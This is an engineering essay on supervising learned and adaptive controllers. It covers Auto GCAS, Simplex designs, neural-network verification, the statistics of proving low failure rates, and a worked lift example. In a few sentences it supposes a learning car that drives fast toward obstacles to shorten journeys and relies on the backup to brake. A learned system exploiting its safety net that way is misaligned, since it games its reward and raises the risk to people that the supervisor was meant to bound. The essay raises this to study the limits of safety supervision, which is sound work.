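The US Air Force has used a switching supervisor on its F-16 fighters since the autumn of 2014. The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) repeatedly predicts the path the aircraft would follow if it began to recover at that moment, and compares it with a stored map of the terrain. If the path would come too close to the ground, the system rolls the wings level and pulls up at 5g.

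In May 2016 a student pilot over Arizona lost consciousness in a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity. Hobbs and colleagues report that the aircraft dived from above 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. Cockpit warnings and radio calls from his instructor had no effect. Auto GCAS took over and levelled the aircraft out less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

Fighter pilots often fly low on purpose, so the designers also had to prevent unnecessary recoveries. One pilot told researchers that a single false pull-up would probably make pilots turn the system off. The designers therefore ranked preventing collisions third among their requirements, after doing no harm and not interfering with the pilot.

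To find out how late the system could act, researchers in 1995 had pilots dive towards the ground at various speeds and angles and pull up when they felt they had to. The researchers used the results to define a nuisance recovery as one where the system could have waited more than 1.5 seconds longer and still cleared the ground. At 400 knots, an aircraft flies about 1,000 feet in that time.

Auto GCAS gives up some protection to avoid causing harm or interfering with the pilot. It does not act during landing or aerial refuelling, at very low speed, or when a subsystem it relies on has failed. The pilot can interrupt a recovery, turn the system off, or choose smaller safety margins for low flying. It needs these precautions because a supervisor with enough authority to save an aircraft can also crash it. If the navigation system failed, for example, Auto GCAS might roll the aircraft upside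 down and pull towards the ground. It uses separate hardware and software checks to guard against single failures of the kind that wrongly activated MCAS on the 737 MAX.

Hobbs and colleagues put the system's reliability at 98%, and say that test pilots trusted it more once they knew this. The Arizona rescue is strong evidence that a simple supervisor can save an aircraft whose main controller has stopped working altogether. But that controller was a person, and trained pilots seldom need rescuing. If a supervisor succeeds in 98 of 100 rescues and the pilot needs one every 100,000 hours, the aircraft will crash about once in 5 million hours. With a learned controller that needs a rescue every 100 hours, it will crash about once in 5,000 hours. Hobbs and colleagues also present run-time assurance as an addition to confidence in the main controller, not a substitute for it.

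### Supervising a neural network

Nesti and colleagues tested a Simplex design on two machines that used neural networks. One was a Furuta pendulum, in which the controller has to balance a rod upright on a hinge at the end of a rotating arm. The other was a small rover with a camera and a laser scanner.

For the pendulum, the team used a Lyapunov function to estimate the region of attraction, the set of states from which the backup would bring the rod upright again. The monitor used this region as the recoverable set. Equations covering every danger to the rover would have been hard to write, so the team set limits on its speed and its distance from obstacles instead. Nesti and colleagues report that the backup prevented the network's faults from making either system fail.

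The design also isolates the supervisor from the network. Both run on the same chip, but a layer of software called a hypervisor keeps them in separate compartments, so a crash or cyberattack in the network's compartment should not reach the monitor or the backup. The time a network takes to run varies, so the monitor can also switch to the backup if the network's answer arrives too late.

These are small machines that can fail without hurting anyone, and Nesti and colleagues acknowledge that controlling a pendulum does not require a neural network. Their results are therefore stronger evidence for the supervisor than for the learned controller.

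### What the supervisor can perceive

The braking monitor needs a measurement of the gap. If that measurement comes from the same network that guides the car, the monitor's calculation will also leave out any pedestrian the network misses.

Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues (2026), in *Synergistic Simplex*, a paper that Sha co-wrote, describe an earlier design that avoids this. Its safety layer finds obstacles in the laser scanner's measurements with a conventional algorithm. From the geometry of the scanner, engineers can prove that the algorithm will detect an obstacle of height y at distance x if

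y ≥ kx + b

where k and b depend on the scanner and the settings of the algorithm. Suppose that k is 0.01 and b is 0.2 metres. The algorithm is then certain to detect an object 0.6 metres tall once it is within 40 metres. With the braking figures from the earlier example, the car could drive at up to 19 m/s and still stop in time. For an object 0.4 metres tall, the certain range falls to 20 metres and the safe speed to about 13 m/s.

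The algorithm detects obstacles but does not identify them. It could stop a car from hitting a school bus, but it could not make the car wait while the bus's stop arm is out, a rule that Waymo's cars broke in Austin. A monitor that enforced that rule would itself need learned perception to recognise the stop arm.

*Safe AI vs Safe use of AI* (Winther and Fredriksen, 2025) argues that designers often use learned perception for safety when they could avoid it. It points out that a car could stay in its lane by following a cable under the road, and avoid collisions with radar and simple rules. This is practical where one organisation controls both the vehicles and the ground they run on, as in a mine or a port. It would be much harder on public roads, where somebody would have to lay and maintain the cables.

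Bansal and colleagues instead let the safety layer use some of the network's results, which safety standards normally forbid. They diagram the dependencies between components and derive conditions under which the original guarantee about obstacles still holds. Their main example is lane detection. The lane detector and the obstacle detector both work from the sensor data, and neither uses the other's output, so an error about the lane does not cause the obstacle detector to miss anything.

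The proof assumes that errors spread only along the connections in the diagram. Two networks that share a camera could both fail in the same glare, although neither depends on the other. Engineers who rely on the proof would need to show that their diagram includes such common causes.

The problem grows when the main system uses large general-purpose models to interpret a scene. In the research agenda *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*, Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026) propose that such models build an explicit description of the objects around the vehicle, which conventional programs can check. They also propose a Simplex layer to supervise the controller. They warn that sensor noise and unfamiliar conditions will carry over into the description, so they would require the perception component to report "unknown" when it is outside its intended conditions.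 The backup could then take over in time, but only if the component can detect unfamiliar conditions, and networks often give no sign that they are in them.

### When there is no time to switch

For some plants, the recoverable set is too small to leave the learned controller much freedom. Take the plant x′ = ax + u from the earlier sections, with an actuator that responds instantly but can push with a strength of at most 1 in either direction. The backup can bring the deviation x back towards zero only if ax is less than 1, so the recoverable set ends at x = 1/a.

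Suppose the monitor checks every 0.1 seconds, and the learned controller might push as hard as possible in the wrong direction between checks. The table shows the largest deviation at which the monitor can safely leave it in control.

| Value of a | Edge of the recoverable set | Largest deviation allowed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.81 |
| 4 | 0.25 | 0.085 |
| 7 | 0.14 | None |

When a is 1, the learned controller can use about four-fifths of the recoverable set, but when a is 4 it can use only a third. If a is above about 6.9, one bad command could make the plant unrecoverable even from a deviation of zero, so the backup would always have to be in control. More frequent checks would help. Checking each command before it reaches the actuator, as Hobbs and colleagues describe, would also help because the monitor could then block only the worst commands.

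Winther and Fredriksen accept this limit. They say that whether a supervisor can work without a separate safety system depends on how fast the plant changes state and whether the switch can happen in time.

Damage is a different problem because engineers verify the backup for a particular plant, and losing part of an aircraft's tail changes the plant. If the main controller has adapted to the damage, the monitor might switch to a backup that can no longer fly the aircraft. Engineers can allow for some damage when they calculate the recoverable set, but they then have to specify how much, which Rushby considered almost impossible to do usefully.

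### The price of caution

A supervisor with wide safety margins can remove much of the learned controller's intended benefit. Bansal and colleagues say that the earlier design could slow a car substantially even when its network made no mistakes, partly because the design's only response was a full stop.

One proposal is to give the learned planner a second attempt. When its planned action breaks a limit, the safety layer sends that limit back and the planner calculates a new action. If the new action passes the same check, the car carries it out. Otherwise, the backup takes over. The car could then steer around an obstacle the planner had missed instead of stopping. The second attempt does not weaken the guarantee, because the car still carries out either an action that has passed the check or the backup's action, which is assumed to be safe. However, replanning takes time. If the planner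 needs 0.1 seconds, a car at 20 m/s has to keep an extra 2 metres in reserve.

The main controller's freedom also depends on what the monitor checks. Winther and Fredriksen note that a monitor that checks each output may reject an unusual command that was better than any conventional one. They prefer a monitor that watches the state of the plant and intervenes as late as possible, where the plant changes slowly enough to allow it.

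A backup that can recover the system from a larger region also helps, because it gives the main controller more room before the monitor has to act. In *Safe Controller Synthesis Using Lyapunov-based Barriers for Linear Hybrid Systems*, Adhikary and Dey (2026) criticise existing methods for guaranteeing only eventual recovery, and only from a small region. They design backups that meet a deadline from the largest region they can find. To meet the deadline, they require a Lyapunov function V to shrink by at least a fixed fraction at every step. For example, if V has to fall to 1% of its starting value within 20 steps, that fraction must be at least 20.6%.

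### Harm from the switch itself

Two controllers that are each stable can make a plant unstable when they take turns. Suppose that x and y are two deviations, and that one controller produces the motion

x′ = −0.1x + y and y′ = −10x − 0.1y

while the other produces

x′ = −0.1x + 10y and y′ = −x − 0.1y

Under either controller alone, the oscillations shrink by about 10% every second. If the system starts at x = 1 and y = 0, running the first controller for half a second brings x to about zero but pushes y to about −3. Running the second controller for the next half second brings y back to about zero but pushes x to about −9. Alternating between two stable controllers has made the deviation about nine times larger in one second.

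A less dramatic problem is chatter, which is rapid switching between the two controllers at the edge of the recoverable set. The backup moves the plant slightly inside the set, the monitor returns control to the main controller, and the main controller moves the plant straight back to the edge. This switching wears out actuators and makes a vehicle unpleasant to ride in.

One remedy is for the monitor to keep the backup in control until the plant is well away from danger, as Auto GCAS does until the aircraft is clear of the terrain. Another is to use a filter, which has no abrupt switch. Adhikary and Dey, who switch among several backups, allow only combinations for which they can show that the system still recovers at the required rate.

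Supervisors can also conflict with one another. Hobbs and colleagues describe an aircraft that is about to hit the ground and also about to leave its permitted airspace. If a separate supervisor handles each danger, the aircraft may avoid the ground by flying into forbidden airspace. A single supervisor that considers both could find a manoeuvre that avoids both, but it costs more and takes longer to develop.

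### A controller that goes on learning

The supervisor does not depend on how the main controller works. Winther and Fredriksen go further and conclude from this that if the safety argument treats the main controller as a black box, it makes no difference whether that controller keeps learning after release. They distinguish "safe AI", which requires evidence about the learned component, from "safe use of AI", which requires evidence about the system around it.

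Designers can add a learning controller to a system that already has an independent safety function, such as the one that shuts down a nuclear reactor. They keep the old controller and add a monitor that returns control to it whenever the learning controller performs badly. Safety still depends on the independent shutdown, so a mistake by the learning controller should at worst cause an unnecessary stop. The designers mainly have to show that the new parts cannot interfere with the shutdown.

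In the second, there is no separate safety function, and the designers have to establish three claims:

- The monitor detects that the system has left its defined limits, and transfers control before it becomes unsafe.
- The old controller can keep the system safe from that point.
- Neither the monitor nor the learning controller can make the old controller fail.

If these claims hold for every possible command, they also hold for whatever the controller learns later. This addresses the worry about continued learning better than any amount of testing the controller, because test results go out of date when the controller changes. However, Winther and Fredriksen base their argument on established theory and report no experiments.

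The argument is weaker when the supervisor sometimes fails, because the risk then depends on how often the main controller needs it. A car rewarded for short journeys might learn to drive fast towards obstacles and rely on the backup to brake. It could pass every check and still trigger the backup a hundred times as often as it did when engineers measured the risk. The operators could count the interventions and stop the learning if the number rose, but the car would already have taken some of the extra risk.

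The supervisor also doesn't limit any harm that its designers did not think of. For example, a car that learned to pass stopped school buses at a safe distance would satisfy all the braking rules in this section.

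## Whether the failures of a learned or changing controller can be bounded

For any danger that a supervisor does not cover, designers have to show that the main controller seldom fails. Critics of learned and adaptive control doubt that anyone can show this for a component that nobody fully understands or that may change over time. Advocates reply that nobody can show it for much of the conventional software that people already trust. Whether it can be shown depends largely on how low a failure rate the application requires.

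### How much testing a claim needs

The most direct evidence for a bound on a controller's failure rate is a long run without failures. If a controller fails at a constant rate of r per hour, the probability that it runs for t hours without failing is e^(−rt), which falls to 5% when rt is about 3. A tester who sees no failure in 3/r hours can therefore claim with 95% confidence that the rate is below r. If the controller fails once during the test, the same claim requires about 4.7/r hours.

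| Claimed limit per hour | Failure-free hours needed | Time with one unit | Time with 1,000 units |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 4 months | 3 hours |
| 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 | 34 years | 12.5 days |
| 1 in 10 million | 30 million | 3,400 years | 3.4 years |
| 1 in a billion | 3 billion | 342,000 years | 342 years |

The last row is the usual limit for catastrophic failures in airliners. Littlewood and Strigini do not consider this limit too strict in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (1993). At that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft still has about a one in ten chance of such a failure over 30 years, and each aircraft has many critical systems.

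*The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) considers ways to estimate very low failure rates without impractically long testing. One is to fix each fault as it appears and extrapolate the improvement in reliability. In one experiment, programmers removed six faults from a program, and its failure probability fell from 98% per input to less than 0.1%. If that trend continued, they would have to remove 23 faults to meet an aviation target, and the last one would take about 340,000 years to appear.

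Another way is to have separate teams write three versions of a program and let the majority decide. If each version fails on one input in a million, independently of the others, two will fail together on only about three inputs in a trillion. But when researchers ran 27 separately written versions of a program on a million inputs, the versions failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Littlewood and Strigini explain that some inputs are harder than others, so different teams tend to go wrong in the same places. Engineers would have to run the test they were trying to avoid to find out how often the versions fail together.

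Butler and Finelli allow an exception for systems that act rarely. If a program handles one input a day and a tester can check each input in a tenth of a second, testing it to the same aviation target takes about 1.3 years. The exception doesn't help with a flight controller that acts ten times a second.

Littlewood and Strigini reach a similar limit by asking how confident an observer should be in a program after watching it run. An observer who starts with no opinion and sees 1,000 hours without failure should give the program an even chance of running another 1,000 hours without failure, and only a one in eleven chance of running another 10,000. To expect a billion hours without failure, the observer must either watch for a billion hours or have strong reasons other than the observed running time.

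The demands on cars are lower than those on aircraft. At 25 miles per hour, human drivers cause about 2.7 deaths per 10 million hours, which is 270 times the aviation limit. Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety* (2016), calculate that driverless cars would have to cover 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that they kill no more often than American drivers. A fleet of 100 test cars driving day and night would take 12.5 years to cover that distance. Measuring the death rate to within 20% would take 8.8 billion miles. A few million miles are enough to set an upper limit on the rate of crashes or injuries.

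Waymo's cars had driven 271 million miles by June 2026, almost the 275 million in that calculation. Those miles would support the claim only if the cars had been in no fatal crash and every version of the software counted as the same driver.

Simulation makes much longer tests possible. The simulator that Kunapuli and colleagues used for their drones simulated 46 days of flight in half an hour. At that speed, one machine could simulate 300,000 hours in under six days, and a thousand machines could simulate 3 billion hours in about two months. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, a review of their earlier paper, welcome this but point out that the uncertainty is then about whether the test equipment is accurate and whether the program that checks each answer is correct. For example, if the simulator omits a glare that blinds the camera once in 100,000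 hours, 3 billion simulated hours will not reveal it.

### What engineers rely on instead

This arithmetic doesn't depend on whether software learns, so it applies equally to conventional flight software. *Design for Validation* recounts that regulators certified the Airbus A320, which depends on such software to fly, even though the head of avionics at the British Civil Aviation Authority conceded that the Authority could not fully verify it. DO-178B, the aviation guideline, found that no method of estimating the probability of software errors deserved enough confidence, and prescribed good practice and documentation instead. Littlewood and Strigini write that the authorities require a very low failure probability and, since nobody can prove it, accept some other, insufficient method.

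*Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* reports that one part of IEC 61508, a general industrial standard, highly recommends statistical testing for the most critical software, while another part acknowledges that such testing can hardly demonstrate the required reliability.

Engineers combine several kinds of indirect evidence. They review the code against its requirements, keep the design simple, change little from one product to the next and separate critical functions from the rest. They also avoid relying too heavily on software. Under British nuclear guidelines of the early 1990s, engineers could not assume that safety software would fail less often than once in 10,000 demands, so a plant that needed better protection also needed a separate safety mechanism.

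Aviation's record suggests that this works. The National Academies put the fatality risk of commercial jets in 2022 at 0.11 per million flights, so a person who flew once a day would on average go about 25,000 years before a fatal accident. But this record covers whole aircraft, including their crews and mechanical backups, and it did not yet exist when the first of those aircraft entered service.

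Some engineers think the pessimism about quantifying reliability has gone too far. In *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, Ashmore (2014) argues that engineers can quantify software reliability in at least one meaningful case, though probably not in all, and that developers who only follow a standard may miss chances to reduce risk. Littlewood and Strigini likewise deny that they ever set a fixed numerical limit, since the limit depends on the system and the evidence its designers can collect.

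Advocates of learning are therefore right that critics cannot demand a billion hours of testing from a neural network but not from conventional software. The stronger objection is that a network lacks much of the indirect evidence available for conventional software. Alexander, Hall-May and colleagues (2007), in *Safety Cases for Advanced Control Software*, explain that engineers could follow the highest aviation standard when developing the program that runs a network and still not know what the control system would do. The program only carries out what the weights specify, and the review would not cover what the network had learned.

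A simple conventional program may also contain no faults, and good practice is evidence that it doesn't. An engineer who is 99% sure that a short shutdown program is perfect can conclude that the chance of a software fault ever making it fail is no more than 1%, however long it runs. A program with a failure rate of one in a billion per hour reaches a 1% chance of failure after 10 million hours. This argument hardly applies to a network that recognises pedestrians, because its developers already know that it makes mistakes.

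Developers of learned components have to replace the missing evidence with something else. *Recommendations on Evidence and Process for Certification of Learning-enabled Components* (Agogino, Brat and colleagues, 2024), a NASA report, lists evidence that could serve for aircraft, including evidence that the training data represent the intended operating conditions and that the network copes with disturbed inputs and with inputs absent from its training data. The report covers only networks that stay fixed after training, and leaves open how much of this evidence would be enough.

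### What an update does to the evidence

Suppose that 1,000 machines run continuously and the developer sends all of them a new version every week, so each version gathers 168,000 hours of service. If evidence from earlier versions doesn't count, a week without failures supports an upper limit of about 1.8 failures per 100,000 hours. The developer then replaces the version to which that limit applies.

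| How the fleet changes | Hours on one unchanged controller | Limit with 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| No updates for a year | 8.7 million | 3.4 in 10 million per hour |
| The same update for every machine each week | 168,000 | 1.8 in 100,000 per hour |
| Separate learning in each machine, with weekly changes | 168 | 1.8 in 100 per hour |

A controller that changes continuously is even harder to assess. Butler and Finelli note that if the probability of failure varies over time, testers must measure it separately at each time of interest. A test of the MH-96 on the X-15 would have missed the excessive gain left over from the spin unless it covered that descent.

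Operators could reply that they are testing the whole process, including the updates. A year of weekly versions without a failure is evidence about the team and its methods. Littlewood and Strigini give a rule for such evidence. After n successes in n attempts, an observer who began with no opinion should expect the next attempt to succeed with probability (n + 1)/(n + 2). After 52 good updates this is 53/54, so the next one has about a 2% chance of being bad. That risk may be tolerable in a warehouse robot, whose operator can restore the old version, but it is far too high for an aircraft.

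### When old evidence carries over

Discarding all earlier evidence is wasteful if an update changes little. When engineers change one of the 30 sets of gains in a table, their tests of the other 29 remain valid, and they have to repeat only the tests of the changed set and of the transitions to and from it. Littlewood and Strigini accept such stepwise improvement provided that the interactions among the parts are simple and well understood. Retraining a network usually fails to meet that condition, because the algorithm may alter every weight to correct one kind of mistake.

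Restarting a test after a fix is sometimes less cautious than keeping the earlier record. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (2025) cites a 1997 result by Littlewood and Wright about software that fails during a test. The tester can fix the fault and start again, or keep the whole record, including the failure, and assume that the fix achieved nothing. If the target is one failure in 100,000 hours and the software fails after 100,000, starting again takes another 300,000 hours, while keeping the record takes about another 374,000. If the failure comes late in a long test, starting again takes longer. In both calculations the tester assumes that the fix did no harm, but Littlewood and Strigini warn that the harm from a bad fix has no upper limit.

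Conservative Bayesian inference is meant to give old evidence some weight, but not too much. In ordinary Bayesian statistics, an assessor has to express a belief about the failure rate as a complete probability distribution, which few people can justify. In the conservative version, the assessor makes only a few statements that evidence can support. The result is the distribution least favourable to the system among all those consistent with these statements.

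Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao (2026), in *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes*, apply it to a driverless car that has completed a winter in a city without failure and now faces the summer. Their example requires confidence that the car fails in fewer than one traffic scenario in 1,000. The assessor makes these statements:

- The failure probability in each season is below one in 10,000, with 80% confidence.
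- Summer is no more dangerous than winter, with 90% confidence. Adverse scenarios make up 9% of summer driving and 14% of winter driving.

After 200 summer scenarios without failure, the assessor can be at least 84.4% confident that the system meets the requirement. Adding 1,000 failure-free winter scenarios raises this to about 89.9% and reduces the number of summer scenarios needed by roughly 120. Further winter driving adds less and less confidence, because it cannot remove the doubt about whether the two seasons are comparable.

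The ratio of about eight to one applies only under these assumptions, but the example shows why long experience with an old version may count for little. The car's software is also the same in both seasons, and Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues leave software updates to future work. Earlier researchers have used the method for a system that replaces an older one, according to *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022), but the assessor must still justify the belief that the new system is no worse. Weather records can support that belief for a change of season. For a retrained network, the developer can replay old recordings and compare the results, but this covers only recorded situations.

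Alexander and colleagues suggest comparing an adaptive controller with an accepted conventional one instead of establishing an absolute failure rate. Designers would show that the adaptive controller behaves like the conventional one wherever the conventional one is safe, and that it also copes with some of the conditions in which the conventional one fails. Engineers can check the first claim by running both controllers on the same inputs. They must also show that behaviour meant for a damaged aircraft cannot appear in a healthy one, the danger Jacklin described.

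### What a neural-network verifier establishes

A test covers only the inputs that the tester tries. A verifier is a program that tries to prove a statement about every input in a stated range. The most common type of neuron outputs a weighted sum of its inputs if that sum is positive, and zero otherwise. A controller with two such neurons might calculate its command u from a deviation x as follows:

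h₁ = max(0, x), h₂ = max(0, x − 0.6), u = −5h₁ + 8h₂

Suppose the designers want to prove that u is negative, and so pushes against the deviation, for every x from 0.1 to 1. A quick method is to find the range of each term separately. The first lies between −5 and −0.5 and the second between 0 and 3.2, so their sum could be as high as 2.7, and this method can't prove that u is negative. An exact verifier checks each combination of active and inactive neurons separately, because the network is a linear formula within each one. Up to x = 0.6, only the first neuron is active, and u = −5x is at most −0.5. Above that, both are active, and u = 3x − 4.8 is at most −1.8. These two cases cover all the infinitely many values of x in the range, so u is negative throughout it.

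Each added neuron can double the number of combinations of active and inactive neurons, which makes verification difficult. A well-known early success involved ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. It chooses between holding course and turning left or right, weakly or strongly. Its designers had computed the choices in advance and stored them in tables of about two gigabytes. To save memory, researchers trained 45 small networks to approximate the tables. Each had 300 neurons, which allow about 2 × 10⁹⁰ combinations.

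In 2017 Guy Katz and colleagues at Stanford University published Reluplex, a verifier that chooses between active and inactive for a neuron only when the proof requires it. They used it to prove, for example, that many of the networks would never advise staying on course when another aircraft was straight ahead and approaching. Reluplex also found inputs for which one network violated a desired property, and it ran out of time on a few other checks.

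Later verifiers have handled much larger networks, including image classifiers with millions of weights, but they usually prove a narrower property. They show that the network's answer stays the same when the pixels of one picture change slightly, so each new picture needs a separate proof.

Size alone is therefore a poor guide to what engineers can verify. The Delft racing drone's control network has 192 neurons, fewer than each ACAS Xu network, and its inputs are physical quantities such as position and speed. Engineers could at least write down properties for this network, but not for the gate detector, because nobody can write a rule for which images contain a gate.

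### From the network to the plant

The proof covers the two-neuron controller but not the plant. If the controller is connected to the earlier plant x′ = ax + u and commands take effect at once, the outcome depends on a. When a is 1, a deviation of 1 changes at 1 − 1.8 = −0.8 per second, so it shrinks, as does every smaller deviation. When a is 4, the same deviation changes at 4 − 1.8 = +2.2 per second and keeps growing, as does any deviation above about 0.69. The command pushes in the right direction in both cases, as the verifier proved, but when a is 4 it is too weak to stop these larger deviations from growing.

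A proof about the closed loop has to cover both the controller and the plant. Engineers usually base such a proof on a certificate, such as the Lyapunov and barrier functions in earlier sections. *Formal Verification of Neural Certificates Done Dynamically* (Henzinger, Kueffner and Yu, 2025) describes a common procedure in which an algorithm trains the controller and a second network that serves as its certificate. A verifier then searches for a state in which the certificate's conditions fail. Any such state goes into the training data, and the cycle repeats until the verifier finds none or time runs out.

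The work grows exponentially with the number of quantities that describe the plant. A simple method that checks every combination of 100 values per quantity needs 10,000 checks for two quantities and a trillion for six. Describing the motion of a rigid aircraft takes twelve quantities, which would require 10²⁴ checks. Better methods avoid many of these checks, but Henzinger and colleagues still regard scale as the main obstacle.

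Their remedy is to verify, while the system runs, only the states it could reach in the next few seconds. The car in the earlier braking example needs 3.8 seconds to stop from 20 m/s. A monitor that observes it every 0.1 seconds would have to verify about 4 seconds ahead and finish each check within 0.1 seconds. Henzinger and colleagues report that the method added little computation in a case study of a satellite approaching another spacecraft. With this method, engineers discover a flaw in the certificate only when the system is in service, so the system needs a safe fallback.

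A proof about a frozen network no longer applies once the developer changes the weights, so the verifier has to run again. A proof about an adaptive controller can cover its future changes, because it concerns the update rule. The Lyapunov argument for the simple adaptive law, for example, holds for every gain the law may reach. Rohrs's plant did not match the model that proofs of this kind assumed, so his examples did not refute them. Littlewood and Strigini note more generally that a proof applies to a formal description of a product and its surroundings, which may differ from the real ones.

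A proof about the whole loop can still be a proof of the wrong requirement. A verifier could have proved that MCAS on the 737 MAX lowered the nose whenever the measured angle of attack was too high. The requirement should have covered the true angle and what the pilots could counteract. Engineers find such errors by studying the aircraft and its crew, not by using a more powerful verifier.

### Which results would change minds

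The most useful evidence for learned controllers would be a public record of failures for each version of a large fleet's software, alongside the developer's prediction made before release. At the crash rate in the insurers' study, a Waymo version that drove 10 million miles would have about 13 crashes, and one with twice that crash rate would have about 26. If a long series of versions performed close to their predictions, the claim that an update is "no worse than before" would rest on measurement instead of judgement, at least for ordinary crashes. If updates that had passed every test sometimes multiplied the crash rate, operators would have to treat each version as almost new.

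Judging how far to trust a proof requires knowing how often properties that engineers have "proved" turn out to be false. Littlewood and Strigini complained in 2011 that nobody collects these figures. If such cases were very rare, a verified network with a clear specification would deserve more trust than most conventional software gets, but if they were common, critics could reasonably give a proof no more weight than another test.

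Defenders of conventional software, too, need evidence that it meets its targets for failure rates. In 2011 Littlewood and Strigini also found no agreement on what failure rate anyone could claim for a system just because its developers had followed the recommended practices. If records from many industries showed that such systems met their targets, critics would have a firm reason to hold learned controllers to the same standard. If the systems often missed their targets, the case for conventional software would depend more on how easily engineers can analyse and repair it than on how rarely it fails.

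## Deciding function by function, and what safety rules allow

The acceptable failure rate for a component depends on what it does, and most machines contain components with very different jobs. A driverless taxi has brakes, a speed controller, a network that recognises pedestrians and a program that decides which passenger to collect next. Its designers can choose the kind of controller separately for each function. They can let the program that assigns passengers learn every day and still build the brake circuit from parts that never change.

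Designers can treat the functions separately only if a fault in one cannot spread to another. If the passenger program shares a processor with the brakes and can crash it, they have to treat the program as brake software.

### Five questions

No standard contains the following list. It combines considerations that Jacklin, Rushby, Littlewood and Strigini, and Winther and Fredriksen raise separately.

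1. What is the worst outcome if the component's output is arbitrary?
2. Can engineers list the variations it will meet, and can sensors tell which one is present?
3. Do the variations arrive faster than engineers can redesign the controller?
4. Is there a safe state to fall back to, and enough time to reach it?
5. What evidence about the component survives a change to it?

An arbitrary output is any command the component has the authority to give, repeated until something stops it. MCAS on the 737 MAX, for example, caused harm by repeating its command. If even the worst sequence of commands would only waste time or money, the designers can use whichever controller performs best, including one that learns in operation.

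If the worst outcome is serious, the choice of controller depends largely on whether the plant has a safe state. If the plant can reach one in time, a simple supervisor can take it there, and the main controller may be a learned one. Without a safe state, the main controller has to be dependable by itself.

How much adaptability is worth having depends on the answers about variations. When engineers can list the variations and sensors can distinguish them, a fixed gain or a gain schedule can supply the variety that Ashby's law requires. Otherwise, it depends on how fast conditions change. If a hinge wears over five years, engineers have time to retune the controller and test it again. But ice can build up on a wing in ten minutes, so the controller has to adjust during flight, either by changing its parameters or by estimating the conditions with a network that has memory but whose weights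 stay fixed.

How often engineers can change a system depends on how much of its safety evidence remains valid after each change. Little of it remains valid after a network is retrained, so an operator who retrains one weekly needs a test that takes less than a week.

### A lift

The functions of a single machine can differ widely in how much adaptability they need. One example is an office building with six passenger lifts, each with a top speed of 2.5 metres per second.

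If a lift's ropes fail, a centrifugal governor triggers a safety brake that clamps the car to its guide rails. A thin rope runs from the car around the governor's pulley. When the car descends too fast, weights on the pulley swing outwards, as they did on Watt's engine, and lock the pulley. The car keeps moving, so the stopped rope pulls the brake's wedges into place. If the governor trips at 3 m/s and the ropes fail while the car is going down at full speed, the car reaches 3 m/s after 14 centimetres. If the wedges take another 0.1 seconds to grip, the car is falling at about 4 m/s by then, and braking at 6 m/s² stops it 1.8 metres below the point where the ropes failed.

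If a lift's overspeed governor failed to trip, everyone in the car could die. The governor's only input is speed, and the dangerous range of speeds stays the same for the life of the lift, so learning would not improve it. A test from last year is also still good evidence that the governor works, because the mechanism changes only through wear, which inspectors check.

The door interlock keeps the car still unless every landing door is closed and locked. Each lock has an electrical contact, and the contacts form a single circuit that powers the motor and holds the main brake open. If any contact opens, the motor loses power and a spring applies the brake. The interlock has to distinguish only two conditions at each door, so a fixed circuit is enough.

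A learned component could still improve the doors, provided that it can only hold them open or reopen them. For example, a camera and a neural network might detect someone hurrying towards the lift. At worst, they would keep the doors open and put the lift out of service. If the network failed to detect someone, the doors would close with no more than the 150 newtons that European rules allow, about the weight of 15 kilogrammes.

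Speed control has to deal with a varying load. Lift engineers commonly make the counterweight as heavy as the empty car plus about half its maximum load. If the maximum is 1,000 kilogrammes, the difference between the two sides ranges from −500 to +500 kilogrammes. A sensor under the floor measures the load, and a formula converts it into the pull that the motor needs to hold the car still. A load of 600 kilogrammes makes the car side 100 kilogrammes heavier, so the pull needed is 100 × 9.8, or 980 newtons. A feedback controller corrects what remains. Friction and rope length change over months, slowly enough for a technician to adjust the settings at a regular service.

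The interlock and the governor limit the harm from bad speed control but don't eliminate it. A car that stops ten centimetres above the floor can still trip a passenger, so the speed controller needs careful testing, though less than the governor does.

Dispatching a lift system means choosing which car answers which call. With six cars and ten waiting calls there are about 60 million possible assignments, and the best one depends on where people want to go next. Traffic patterns change when a new tenant moves in or a canteen changes its hours. In 1996 Robert Crites and Andrew Barto used reinforcement learning to train networks to dispatch four simulated lifts in a ten-storey building, and achieved shorter waits than the best conventional methods they knew of.

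The dispatcher can only send a car to a floor, and every floor is a permitted destination. Even random decisions would only make passengers wait longer, so the dispatcher may keep learning in service. The designers should still add a few fixed rules, such as sending the nearest car to any call older than two minutes. Firefighters also need a control that bypasses the dispatcher.

| | Governor and safety brake | Door interlock | Speed control | Dispatching |
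|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worst arbitrary output | Fatal fall | Fatal fall or crushing | A jolt or a step at the door | Long waits |
| Variations | One known speed limit | Locked or unlocked | Load, which a sensor measures | Traffic, which nobody can list fully |
| Speed of change | Slow wear | Slow wear | Load at every stop, friction over months | Hours to months |
| Safe state | Car clamped to its rails | Car stationary | Car stationary | Fixed dispatching rule |
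| Evidence after a change | Repeat the test | Repeat the test | Repeat tests at several loads | Compare waiting times |
| Suitable design | Mechanical | Fixed circuit | Fixed software with a load sensor | Learning in operation |

The same function can need a different design in another building. In a hospital, a bad dispatching decision could delay a patient on the way to surgery, so designers might reserve one car for emergencies under a fixed rule. A dispatcher can also cause harm indirectly. If it learns to shorten waits by making 20% more trips, the doors open and close 20% more often, and the locks wear out sooner.

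### A damaged aircraft

The lift is an easy case because it can always stop. An aircraft that has lost part of its tail must keep flying until it lands. Nobody can list every form of damage, and the change is instant. A wrong command could be fatal, which favours a fixed controller, but a fixed controller may no longer be able to fly the aircraft. The five questions help to divide the function into parts, but they do not settle this case.

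If damage beyond the fixed controller's abilities occurred once in 100 million flight hours, and an adaptive controller saved half of those aircraft, it would prevent one crash per 200 million hours. If it were active on every flight, it would improve safety overall only if it caused fewer than one crash per 200 million hours in healthy aircraft. Showing this would take about 600 million flight hours without such a crash.

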